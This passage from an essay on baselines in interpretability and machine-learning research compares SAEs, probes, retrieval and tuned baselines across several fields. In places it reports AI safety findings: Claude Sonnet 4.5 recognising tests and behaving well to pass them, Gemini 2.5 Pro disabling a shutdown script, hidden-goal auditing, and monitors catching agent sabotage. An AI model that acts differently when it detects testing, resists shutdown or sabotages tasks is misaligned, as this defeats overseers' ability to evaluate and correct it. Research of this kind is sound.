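The post attributes the result to the dataset being too simple and doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. Marks mostly agrees that the task was easier than he had thought, but in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* he writes that he will worry SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion doesn't. Even if deleting words fails on a harder task, SHIFT might fail there too, if deleting words is all it does. Marks had compared SHIFT with the only reasonable baseline he could think of, and he now stresses that a method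 has to beat the best baseline that exists.

He still defends the idea behind SHIFT, which is to remove a known pattern without data that isolates it. He guesses that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the value comes from checking or changing how a model reasons when there is no data for doing so through ordinary training. One reply asked whether such data would ever be unavailable in practice if people put as much effort into creating it as into interpretability.

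Marks says that for the biographies, SHIFT would lose to someone who simply collected better examples. Better examples are harder to get in his other cases. If all the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier will learn to recognise the hospital, and fixing the data might mean moving sick patients. And if a model behaves badly only when it can detect with certainty that nobody is testing it, no test that people can build will separate it from a genuinely well-behaved model. None of the three simple baselines would solve that problem.

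### Does a probe count as interpretability?

In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks defines interpretability as "techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation". A probe used only as a classifier doesn't qualify, because nobody has to understand the direction it found. By this definition, the DeepMind result on harmful requests was a loss for interpretability in general. The probe that exposed the punctuation qualifies because the researchers looked at what it responded to.

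Others define interpretability more broadly. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts argues that limiting the field to analysis, and leaving out the use of interpretability to improve models, is too narrow. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger calls probing "pretty much the standard approach" to predicting what models are thinking about. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, treats what such work is called as unimportant, so long as people with interpretability skills are solving problems that matter.

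An engineer can ignore this dispute. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether looking inside the model helped, but they would learn more from another baseline than from a definition. A probe reads activations, so researchers can compare it with a method that doesn't, such as a classifier trained on the text or a prompt that asks the model directly. Marks knows of no published work on classifying statements as true or false in which a well-tuned prompt wouldn't have been a very strong baseline. If a probe beats that prompt, reading the activations helped, whichever definition we use.

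### Is a supervised baseline unfair?

One commenter on the DeepMind post thought the comparison was unfair because an SAE learns without labels, whereas a linear probe is trained on labelled examples of the exact concept in question and should find something close to the best direction for it. SAE latents also contain less information than the activations they are computed from, and Peng and colleagues give this as the reason SAEs do worse at concept detection.

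But the DeepMind team used labelled examples for the SAE probes too, both to choose the latents and to fit the classifier on them. Both methods were supervised classifiers that differed only in their inputs, so the comparison was a fair test of whether latents are the better input.

The same commenter's stronger point was that the SAE may have learned the model's own notion of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the one behind the dataset's labels. A latent that captured the model's notion perfectly would then be marked wrong wherever the two differ. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse. That would better test whether SAEs find the model's own concepts, but SAEs would still need to be compared with probes because, as Geiger points out, researchers can also train a probe to predict what a model will do.

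Marks's rule is that an interpretability method should win a "fair fight", in which the baselines have the same data and the same access to the model. A supervised baseline is fair if the task comes with labels, but not if the point of the method is to work without them. In a "no holds barred" contest, the competitor may also collect new data. Marks doesn't ask for that yet, because he thinks a fair fight already gives most of the evidence that an insight is real. But someone who advertises an SAE as a way to avoid labelling should at least report how many labels a probe would need to match it, since most people would rather label the examples if a probe needs only twenty.

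### Which comparison does each claim need?

Google DeepMind divides research contributions into methodology (insight into how best to solve a type of problem) and understanding (insight into a phenomenon). It considers baselines crucial for methodology. For understanding, it asks researchers to derive non-trivial predictions from their explanation and test them, and the explanation must also matter for safety.

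The team thinks most of interpretability's useful contributions are methodological, including many that seem to be about understanding models. Facts about a current model may not hold for future ones, but a good method for finding such facts might still work. The team gives the example of researchers who used SAEs to study hallucination and found latents whose activity depended on whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make the model invent answers or claim not to know the answers to simple questions. The team values this result more as evidence that SAEs can discover things than for what it revealed about hallucination.

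Methodology covers both better methods and discovery tools, which need different baselines. A demonstration that something is possible doesn't fit neatly into either category.

| Claim | What to compare with | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| This method is better | The best existing method, with the same data and access | The existing method does as well |
| This tool discovers things | Other ways of discovering things | They find the same things as easily |
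| This explains the phenomenon | Rival explanations, on cases where their predictions differ | A rival predicts the results as well |
| This is possible | A control without the supposed cause | The control gives the same result |

One outcome is that researchers gain a better method. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Anyone who proposes a more elaborate way of suppressing test awareness now has to beat that vector. They also need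 a control, because a vector might raise the rate through side effects unrelated to awareness.

A linear probe is the wrong baseline for a discovery tool, because it has to be given the concept to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used better baselines. In one test, the researchers planted ten texts with artificial correlations in a dataset, such as Croatian text full of emojis, and checked which methods found the correlations. The SAE method did, but a language model that read the texts directly did not do so reliably, and shuffling the dataset could be enough to make it fail.

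A newer baseline is harder to beat. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether SAEs find anything that a search through stored activations would miss. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around it, and let a language-model agent search them. Given an activation list a, the agent retrieves the most similar stored activations, reads their texts and guesses a common theme. It then averages the relevant ones into a direction u of length 1 and removes that direction:

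a′ = a − (u · a)u

Searching again with a′ finds the next theme. The procedure needs no training. Using summaries of bills in Congress and short Wikipedia texts, the researchers asked for the five main concepts in a passage's average activation. The agent scored 1.6 to 1.9 times as high on covering these concepts as the trained methods, an SAE and a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations.

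The comparison favoured the agent in some ways. It could search repeatedly, while the SAE pipeline produced one ranked list of latents. When the agent did badly on the bills because the stored documents included little legal text, Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents. They regard this flexibility as an advantage of their method, and in practice it is, but they did not adapt the SAE in a similar way. They also used a general-purpose SAE. In the main study that Peng and colleagues cite, the researchers trained an SAE on the texts they wanted to analyse and looked for patterns across the whole collection, so their result stands for now. Still, a paper that presents an SAE as a discovery tool should include retrieval among its baselines.

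DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. An alarming possibility was self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. A confused model should comply once the instructions are clear, while a model trying to preserve itself would have no reason to. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This successful prediction supports the team's explanation, which it reached without an SAE. An explanation found with an SAE would have had to pass the same test.

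Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, use an invented example to show what happens when nobody looks for a case that separates rival interpretations. A translation model has a neuron that is active whenever the model picks the masculine Spanish word for "doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for either "doctor" or "man". The model looks biased if the neuron stands for "doctor" but not if it stands for "man", and more data of the same kind won't help tell which is right.

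Ordinary baselines are still useful in this kind of work. Another project compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model writes "Wait" and goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right moments. They had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to choose when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. DeepMind says it matters little whether the method of comparing the two models was the best available, since the contribution is the insight. But readers need baselines to interpret "a substantial part". One obvious choice would be a base model that backtracks at random moments.

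Marks presents the hidden-goal game as a proof of concept, showing that interpretability can trace a set of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, to a single motive. He says that interpretability may not be the best way to find this out, so the success of semantic search doesn't refute his claim. A control experiment would cast doubt on it if auditors "found" the same motive in a model whose odd habits were unrelated.

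Marks's favourite example of a failed control is the saliency map, a picture of which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. The maps looked convincing because they highlighted features such as a bird's outline, eye and beak. In 2018, however, researchers produced equally convincing maps from networks with random weights. The maps had mostly been highlighting edges, and comparing different kinds of saliency map would not have revealed this.

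## Why do papers on new methods neglect simple comparisons?

Researchers complained about weak baselines long before SAEs existed, and counts in two other fields show that the problem is common. The evidence on its causes is more uneven. Selective reporting is the best-measured cause, while evidence for the others comes mostly from case histories and what researchers say about their own habits.

### Counts from other fields

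The best-known diagnosis comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines. Researchers in this field test ranking methods on shared collections of documents and queries, many from a series of evaluations called TREC. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) reviewed a decade of results on these collections. Dozens of papers had reported improvements, often statistically significant, but there was little evidence that search had improved overall.

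In a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues tabulated the scores from 108 papers. Terrier, a search system that anyone could download, scored 0.248 on one collection, which beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. The papers used 83 different test collections, so few readers could have noticed the lack of progress. Scores did rise on one web-search task.

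In machine learning, Sculley and colleagues (2018) reached a similar diagnosis, blaming a "research and publication culture that emphasizes wins". *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) applied that phrase to search. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes papers that credit a new network design with gains that came from better hyperparameter tuning. In one case it cites, researchers compared several language-model designs on an equal footing, and a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt call their account of the causes speculation and include their own papers among the bad examples.

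Lin's essay discussed only two papers, so his colleagues collected 109 for *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019). All 109 reported scores on a TREC collection from 2004. In 36 of them (33%), the baseline scored below the median entry in the original 2004 evaluation. In 65, even the best result was below an older method's score with default settings. Some of these papers had other aims, such as speed, so they had less need for a strong baseline.

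The count of 60 weak baselines in 76 papers on fluid dynamics came from a stricter procedure. McGreivy and Hakim searched the publication lists of 258 authors, along with every paper that cited either of two key works, up to April 2023. They kept 82 papers that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a conventional solver, and 76 of these claimed that the neural network won. For each of the 76, they checked whether the comparison was made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the conventional solver was efficient for the problem. When unsure, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. Fourteen papers passed and two were borderline.

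The ten reruns focused on highly cited papers. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the one in the paper. With the stronger baseline, the most cited method on the list went from about 1,000 times faster than the conventional solver to 7 times faster.

The 33% and 79% figures aren't comparable, because falling below the median of a 2004 competition is a much worse failure than falling short of the state of the art. There seems to be no similar count for AI safety papers. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that read and change activations, calls for more rigorous ways of comparing them, but this isn't evidence of how many papers lack rigorous comparisons.

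### A better baseline shrinks the gain

When a team improves its baseline, it shrinks the gain it can report for its new method. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new method is right 84% of the time and a simple one with default settings is right 78% of the time, with four days left before a conference deadline. Each day of work on the new method adds half a point, so four days would widen its lead from 6 points to 8. The baseline improves faster because nobody has worked on it yet. Two days of work would add 4 points, and four days would add 6, which would eliminate the lead.

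| How the team spends its four days (invented figures) | New method | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the new method | 86% | 78% | 8 points |
| Two days on each | 85% | 82% | 3 points |
| All on the baseline | 84% | 84% | none |

The team could honestly publish any row, but if reviewers prefer large gains, it does best by doing no work on the baseline. The first row shows an 8-point advantage for the new method. With four days of work on each, the new method would score 86% and the baseline 84%, an advantage of only 2 points.

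Lin describes a paper at a leading conference that reported an average precision of 0.2971 for its neural ranking model. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting relevant documents near the top. The paper's strongest older baseline, which adds words from the top results to the query and searches again, scored 0.2865. Lin thoroughly tuned that kind of method, starting from a slightly better ranking formula, and got 0.2973. The neural model kept a small lead on a second measure, but most of the improvement disappeared.

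Lin suspects that researchers are generally less rigorous about tuning baselines than they should be, since a well-tuned baseline "only reduces the 'amount of winning'". He attributes this to confirmation bias and says he isn't alleging misconduct. If reviewers do reward large gains and new techniques, researchers have an incentive to tune baselines less carefully, because a stronger baseline shrinks the gain they can report.

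Lipton and Steinhardt say that peer review in machine learning "places a premium on technical novelty". Data from ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, are at least consistent with this. ICLR reviewers scored papers on novelty for 2022 and 2023, and *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) compares 100 papers that scored high on technical novelty with 100 that scored low. ICLR accepted 88 of the high-scoring papers and rejected 99 of the low-scoring ones.

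The difference is huge, but it doesn't show that novelty got the papers accepted. The same reviewers scored novelty and recommended the decision, so a reviewer who liked a paper for other reasons may have scored it higher on everything. The comparison also leaves out the middle of the range, where most of the difficult decisions are. The split was at least as sharp for empirical novelty, meaning new experimental findings, with 95 of the top 100 papers accepted and 99 of the bottom 100 rejected. A paper with a surprising result about a simple method could score well on empirical novelty.

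Other data from peer review provide even weaker evidence. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) finds that papers citing older work got lower scores for empirical novelty, which might discourage authors from discussing old, simple methods. But the correlation is only about 0.09 across 6,374 papers, so the age of the references accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

Reviewers also complain about baselines. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorts the weaknesses mentioned in reviews into 14 groups, one of which is weak or insufficient comparison with baselines. Reviews written by language models raised this complaint especially often, while human reviewers were more likely to complain about computing costs. Expecting the complaint gives authors a reason to include more baselines, but a weaker reason to tune them well. A reviewer can see from a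 table that a method is missing but can't easily tell that it was run with poor settings.

The appeal of large gains is a very plausible reason for papers to use weak baselines, but the evidence for it is only indirect. McGreivy and Hakim found that papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements. This would happen even if every author chose a baseline at random, since a weak baseline inflates any gain. A more direct test would be to send reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with a weak baseline and a large gain and the other with a strong baseline and a small gain.

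### Unwelcome comparisons go missing

Selective reporting affects comparisons that researchers have already run or whose outcome they already know. Of the 82 papers in the fluid-dynamics review, 76 claimed that the neural network outperformed the baseline and four claimed that it did worse. McGreivy and Hakim also took a wider random sample of papers on machine learning for partial differential equations. Among the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. The most direct evidence comes from three papers in the main review that compared their method with a strong baseline in the body and a weaker one in the abstract.

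McGreivy and Hakim's most striking evidence is what they call a natural experiment. Physics-informed neural networks are a popular way of solving these equations, but specialists know that they are much slower than conventional solvers on the standard problems. McGreivy and Hakim compared a random sample of 60 papers that used these networks with the 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional solver. The abstract gave the relative speed or the relative amount of computation in 8% of the first group and 80% of the second.

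Most of this gap between the abstracts comes from how the two groups were chosen. A winning paper was included only if it compared its speed with a conventional solver's, a requirement the losing papers did not have to meet. Only seven of the 60 losing papers made the comparison anywhere, and five of those seven (71%) put it in the abstract, not far from the winners' 80%.

In the other 53 papers, researchers used a method that they had good reason to think was slower, and they didn't say so. Some may have thought this too well known to mention, or may have been interested in something other than speed. But a newcomer who read only these papers would rarely learn that the conventional solver was better, and that is harmful whatever the motive.

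In interpretability, a useful comparison can also disappear without anyone leaving it out. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an influential paper on reading and controlling concepts through a model's activations, includes a comparison of several ways to find a direction for "utility", roughly how good a situation is for the person in it. The researchers put each direction through three tests:

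- **Correlation:** can the direction tell better situations from worse ones?
- **Manipulation:** does adding it change what the model writes? The model continued 250 half-finished scenarios, and a separate classifier judged whether the continuations became more positive.
- **Termination:** does the model's accuracy drop when the direction is removed?

Logistic regression was the most accurate on the first test, but the direction it found hardly changed the model's behaviour. Difference in means, the simplest of the supervised methods, did best overall. This was useful to know in 2023, when many researchers were about to spend years on more elaborate ways of finding directions.

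The finding takes up one figure and one paragraph, about twenty pages into a long paper. The paragraph ends by recommending a variety of tests but doesn't recommend trying difference in means first. One of the researchers involved has since said the results might have been better as a separate paper. The comparison also left out SAEs, which were only just being developed.

This is a mild case, because the team plainly named the winning method in the main text and the result didn't undermine the paper's argument. Principal component analysis, an unsupervised method the team used for some of its other experiments, did well on all three tests. The example shows how little attention a simple method gets when its success is a detail in a paper about something else, but it doesn't show that anyone suppressed an awkward result.

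### The cost of other people's methods

Running a rival method properly can be a lot of work. Published descriptions leave out many small decisions, and Lin cites a study of four search systems that were all described as implementing the same standard formula but ranked documents with substantially different success. An author who wants to compare against that formula has to choose which version to use. McGreivy and Hakim write that even people with years of experience in fluid dynamics find it hard to predict which conventional solver will be fastest on a given problem.

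Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from April 2026, gives an idea of the time and money involved. Two researchers spent seven days working on four promising methods from earlier research, or three and a half person-days per method. Anthropic then set AI agents to work on the same problem, at about $22 per agent-hour including model training.

Later in 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimated in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, excluding hardware, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At $150 an hour, three and a half eight-hour days of human work cost $4,200. The same number of agent-hours costs about $600 at Anthropic's higher figure. The comparison is rough because an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, but the agents could take several times as long and still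 be cheaper.

Chen and colleagues also gave agents a task very close to implementing a baseline. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for fixing problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In one experiment, an agent received one idea in writing, with instructions to implement it faithfully, fill in missing details, and measure the result before trying to improve it. Another AI model checked that the code matched the agent's written description. So by 2026, a team with access to such agents can no longer easily say that it had no time to code a competing published method.

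However, the same agents also make it easier to improve the new method. In the main comparison, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that had human ideas. But the agents' method was the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues point this out, add that picking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards, and decline to treat it as a direct comparison.

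Agents that started from a human idea and were free to develop or abandon it did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Because they could abandon the idea, this isn't quite a test of well-tuned baselines either, but it suggests that much of the original gap may have come from the extra attempts.

Anthropic's earlier experiment had a similar imbalance. The task was to train a stronger model using a weaker one as its teacher, and the score was the share of the possible improvement that the stronger model achieved. The humans, working on older methods, reached 23%. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of work, several times what two people can do in a week. The older methods received less than 800 hours of work, though a gap this large may well have remained if they had received more.

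Limited resources don't explain why papers omit the simplest methods. They can explain why a paper on SAEs omits another elaborate method, but anyone who can train an SAE can easily fit a linear probe or compute a difference in means.

### A taste for elaborate techniques

Some researchers like complicated methods, or hope for so much from them that simple ones seem dull. Google DeepMind's team came to suspect that the field had over-invested in SAEs, and Subhash and Josh admitted they had wanted SAEs to win. Lin describes neural methods as "new, shiny" and says they have enchanted students, many of whom can hardly believe anything existed before neural networks.

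McGreivy and Hakim write that well-intentioned researchers in their field look for ways machine learning could be useful to science, and so become less interested in reporting ways it isn't. They also point out that careers and well-paid jobs depend on the presumption that it will be useful.

All of this evidence is testimony, and it is hard to separate from the incentive to report large gains. When Lipton was a junior PhD student, an experienced colleague who had no fondness for equations advised him that a paper needed more of them because of how reviewers behave. A researcher who adds equations to get past reviewers will write much the same paper as one who loves elaborate mathematics.

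Conference reviewers can't be the whole explanation, though. Some of the most influential interpretability work, including Anthropic's series of reports on language models, was published on a company's website without conference review. Researchers who publish this way still want attention, but they have more freedom to report that a simple method worked just as well. They often didn't check whether one did, which suggests that enthusiasm matters too.

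### Scores that a rival cannot have

A paper that judges an SAE by its reconstruction error at a given sparsity can compare it with other SAEs but not with a linear probe, which doesn't reconstruct anything. Successive SAE designs improved on this measure for more than a year while hardly getting better at probing. Researchers had no list of a model's true concepts to test SAEs against, so their choice of measure doesn't show that they were trying to avoid a comparison with probes.

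Research on search had a milder form of the same problem. All search methods produce rankings, so anyone could have compared them. But a typical paper added one idea to a basic system and compared that system with and without the idea. This shows whether the idea improves the basic system, but not whether it would improve a better one, which may already use the same information.

Yang and colleagues tested this in 2019 by adding neural ranking models to a strong, well-tuned older method. They combined the two scores for each document:

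score = α · (neural score) + (1 − α) · (older method's score)

They set the neural model's weight, α, to whatever worked best on held-out data. Only one of the five neural models produced a statistically significant improvement, raising average precision from 0.303 to 0.315. That model's original paper had reported a gain about twice as large, 0.024, over a baseline of 0.255.

The experiment tested one software package's versions of the models, trained on little data, so it doesn't show that neural ranking was worthless. One of the five gains was real, but readers of the original papers couldn't tell which one.

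### Communities that don't read one another

By the time AI safety researchers took up language models in large numbers, other researchers had already argued about baselines. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that study the insides of language models. One grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, and was publishing such studies by 2016. The other grew out of the AI safety movement and work on image models, turned to language around 2021, and called its work mechanistic interpretability.

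NLP researchers used probes early on to find out what linguistic information a network contained. Critics soon objected that these studies lacked proper baselines. In 2018 and 2019, researchers found that many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, which should not happen if the score measures what a model has learned. The community responded with control tasks, simpler probes and measures that account for a probe's complexity.

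Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability would not have come across any of this. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the field's popular tutorials and guides often begin their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022. They argue that the newer community has often reinvented the older one's methods and is repeating its debates, and that many of the criticisms once made of probes also apply to SAEs. Different terms made the overlap harder to see. Machine-learning researchers had been studying "entangled" representations, in which one neuron helps represent several concepts, since at least 2012. Safety researchers later worked on much the same problem under the names "polysemanticity" and "superposition".

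Saphra and Wiegreffe took part in the history they describe and write mainly from the NLP side. But the survey by Barez and colleagues, which has authors from both sides, also describes early research on similar questions as proceeding separately. Neither paper measures how much harm the separation did. Someone could estimate this by checking whether interpretability papers that cite the older work on probing are more likely to include a control or a simple baseline.

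Two cases give reason to doubt that ignorance is the main cause. The founders of mechanistic interpretability knew what happens when a method lacks a control. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term in part to distinguish the new work from saliency maps, which researchers were increasingly sceptical of at the time. Search researchers had been warned at one of their own main conferences by Armstrong and colleagues, whose paper had more than 130 citations by October 2018, yet a third of the papers that Yang and colleagues counted still had a baseline below the 2004 median.

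## What makes a comparison fair in tuning, compute and data?

Researchers who try more settings for the new method than for the baseline can announce a gain that doesn't exist, even if they pick a good baseline and report every result honestly.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a researcher who reports the best of 20 tries for the new method but gives the baseline only one will find an average gain of about 0.93 points. The new method will score higher 95% of the time, because each of the 21 tries is equally likely to be the highest and 20 of them belong to it.

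| Number of tries | Expected best score, relative to a single try |
|---|---|
| 5 | +0.58 |
| 10 | +0.77 |
| 20 | +0.93 |
| 100 | +1.25 |

The first few tuning tries matter most. If the new method gets 100 tries, giving the baseline ten instead of one cuts the false gain from 1.25 points to about 0.5.

Scores usually vary both because some settings are better and because of luck, and each cause needs a different remedy. A better setting will keep its advantage on new data, so the researcher should put the same effort into choosing the baseline's settings, which is called tuning parity. Because an advantage that comes from luck will disappear on a rerun, the researcher should also rerun both methods before comparing them.

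### Expected score for a given budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how good a method's best score is likely to be after any given number of tries. A researcher who has already tried many random settings can estimate this without running anything new:

E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the scores v that the researcher observed, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of tries that scored v or less. The best of n tries scores v or less only if all n do, so the formula raises this share to the power n. The term in brackets is the probability that the best score is exactly v.

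With four tries that scored 80, 82, 84 and 90, the formula gives an expected best of two of 86.0. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is slightly too low on average, because the formula can draw the same try twice. Their corrected version averages the best score over all pairs of different tries, which gives 86.7 here. In one simulation with 25 tries, the original formula ranked two text classifiers in the wrong order.

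If the expected best score is plotted against the number of settings tried, n, the curves for two methods can cross. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on sorting film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression was better with fewer than about ten tries, and the network was better with more. Reporting only the best scores found, 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network, would have hidden this. Each try took 39 seconds for the network and under two for logistic regression, so logistic regression would have stayed ahead for longer on a plot against time.

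Readers rarely got enough information to draw such a curve. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a leading language-processing conference in 2018, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% reported how many settings were tried.

### Three fields that retuned their baselines

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, ran the comparison that Lipton and Steinhardt cite, in which the LSTM, a design from 1997, beat newer designs for language models. They used an automatic tuner on the LSTM and on two newer designs, one of which came from an automated search. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. All the models have between 24 and 28 million parameters.

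| Design | Earlier published score | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning improved all three models, the LSTM most. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it heavily during development, and they consider such tuning nearly unavoidable. They couldn't rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, and on a third dataset the LSTM and the highway network performed about equally. They also tested the common shortcut of copying settings from another dataset. On a second dataset, an LSTM with copied settings had a perplexity of 83.2, and tuning on that dataset lowered it to 69.1.

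In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network. They tried 100 settings for each version on each of four datasets, then retrained with the best setting in each case 50 times from different random starting points. Reproducing the experiments would take nearly seven years on one graphics processor. They concluded that most versions reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that a "bad" version tuned with a lot of compute can beat a "good" one tuned with little.

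The results in the paper's own table are less even than this suggests. One version, WGAN, had a better average score than the standard version on all four datasets, and the difference was large on pictures of faces (41.3 against 55.0, where lower is better). But WGAN also depended more on tuning its settings for each dataset, so its lead would probably shrink if there were little time to tune.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. Many papers in the field had claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 14 methods with the same network, image processing and automatic search for settings. Methods published between 2006 and 2019 showed almost no improvement in accuracy over time. On a dataset of birds, the contrastive loss had the highest accuracy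 on one common measure, at 68.1%. On cars and on shop products, the best method beat it by only three or four percentage points.

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper. It implemented the contrastive loss in a way that used only a small part of the information in each batch of images, and it set a key parameter of another classic method to 1 when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the methods. Some also compared a new method on a stronger network with old methods on a weaker one. Most papers had no separate validation data, so researchers chose settings, and often when to stop training, based on the test score.

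### Optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. Most developers of language models use one called AdamW. Researchers have proposed many others, typically claiming that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the papers making these claims had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing one of those settings, the learning rate, made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as large as most of the gains claimed for the other optimisers.

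The team then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers in the same way. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated this until nothing did. They measured speed by how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same prediction error. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, a model trained with Muon, one of the best new optimisers, averaged 67.0% on ten standard tests, compared with 67.2% for one trained with AdamW. Soap is another optimiser, and its inventors had tuned their baseline separately. Their claim that it was 1.4 times as fast was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

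Giving every optimiser identical settings would also be unfair. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for a related optimiser called Lion. A paper that uses 0.1 for both may put Lion at a disadvantage while appearing careful.

Poor tuning can also hide a real gain, a complaint made about the SAEs in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon, Soap and a third optimiser stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This required adjusting the settings correctly for each model size. With the wrong adjustment, the gain quickly vanished as models grew.

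The two studies disagree about larger models, where a full search takes a lot of computation and researchers instead predict good settings from smaller models. Wen and colleagues checked their predictions for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, so the baseline was probably close to its best. They describe no such check for Muon, whose predicted settings may have been worse. Small errors in the settings matter a lot, because Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in a model's prediction error can correspond to a 40% change in the computation needed. But both studies found a gain of at most about 1.4 times, well below the usual claim of 2.

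### Labels, access and prompts

In AI safety and interpretability, researchers need to match more than settings. The most obvious other thing to match is the number of labels, including any used to choose an SAE latent, a layer or a threshold. Dodge and colleagues' tuning curves, redrawn with the number of labelled examples on the horizontal axis, would show how many labels a method saves.

Access to a model's internals is harder to match, because some methods can't work without it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares how well sabotage is caught by probes on an AI agent's activations and by monitors that read only text. Running the monitors was expensive, so in one set of tests they scored only about every fourth step, while the probes scored all of them. The paper also compares them on only the steps that both had scored, and the main probe still did better than every monitor. This second comparison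 uses the same test cases for both methods, but the probe still has access that the monitors lack. That is fine for a developer who has the activations, but a customer who can only send text to the model couldn't use the probe.

Prompts are usually the easiest baseline to try, and researchers seldom report how long they worked on them, though that effort matters. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares automatic ways of improving a prompt within a fixed budget. With one small model, scores ranged from 57 to 70 on one benchmark, but only from 50 to 54 on another, depending on which method had produced the prompt. A method that beats a prompt someone wrote in five minutes might not beat one that took more work. Authors could report how many versions of the prompt they scored, as they would report the number of settings they tried.

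### Training cost and cost per use

Compute matching means comparing methods at an equal compute budget, but the winner can depend on how researchers measure that budget. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) gave the optimisers Muon and AdamW 23 candidate settings each on two small language models and two image-classification tasks. Muon did better in all 20 paired runs when both optimisers had processed the same amount of data. When both had trained for the same time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW was 3 to 7% better on language. Their Muon code processed data less than half as fast as AdamW. Faster code would change the equal-time result but not the equal-data result, and Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good code can cut Muon's overhead per step to under 10%.

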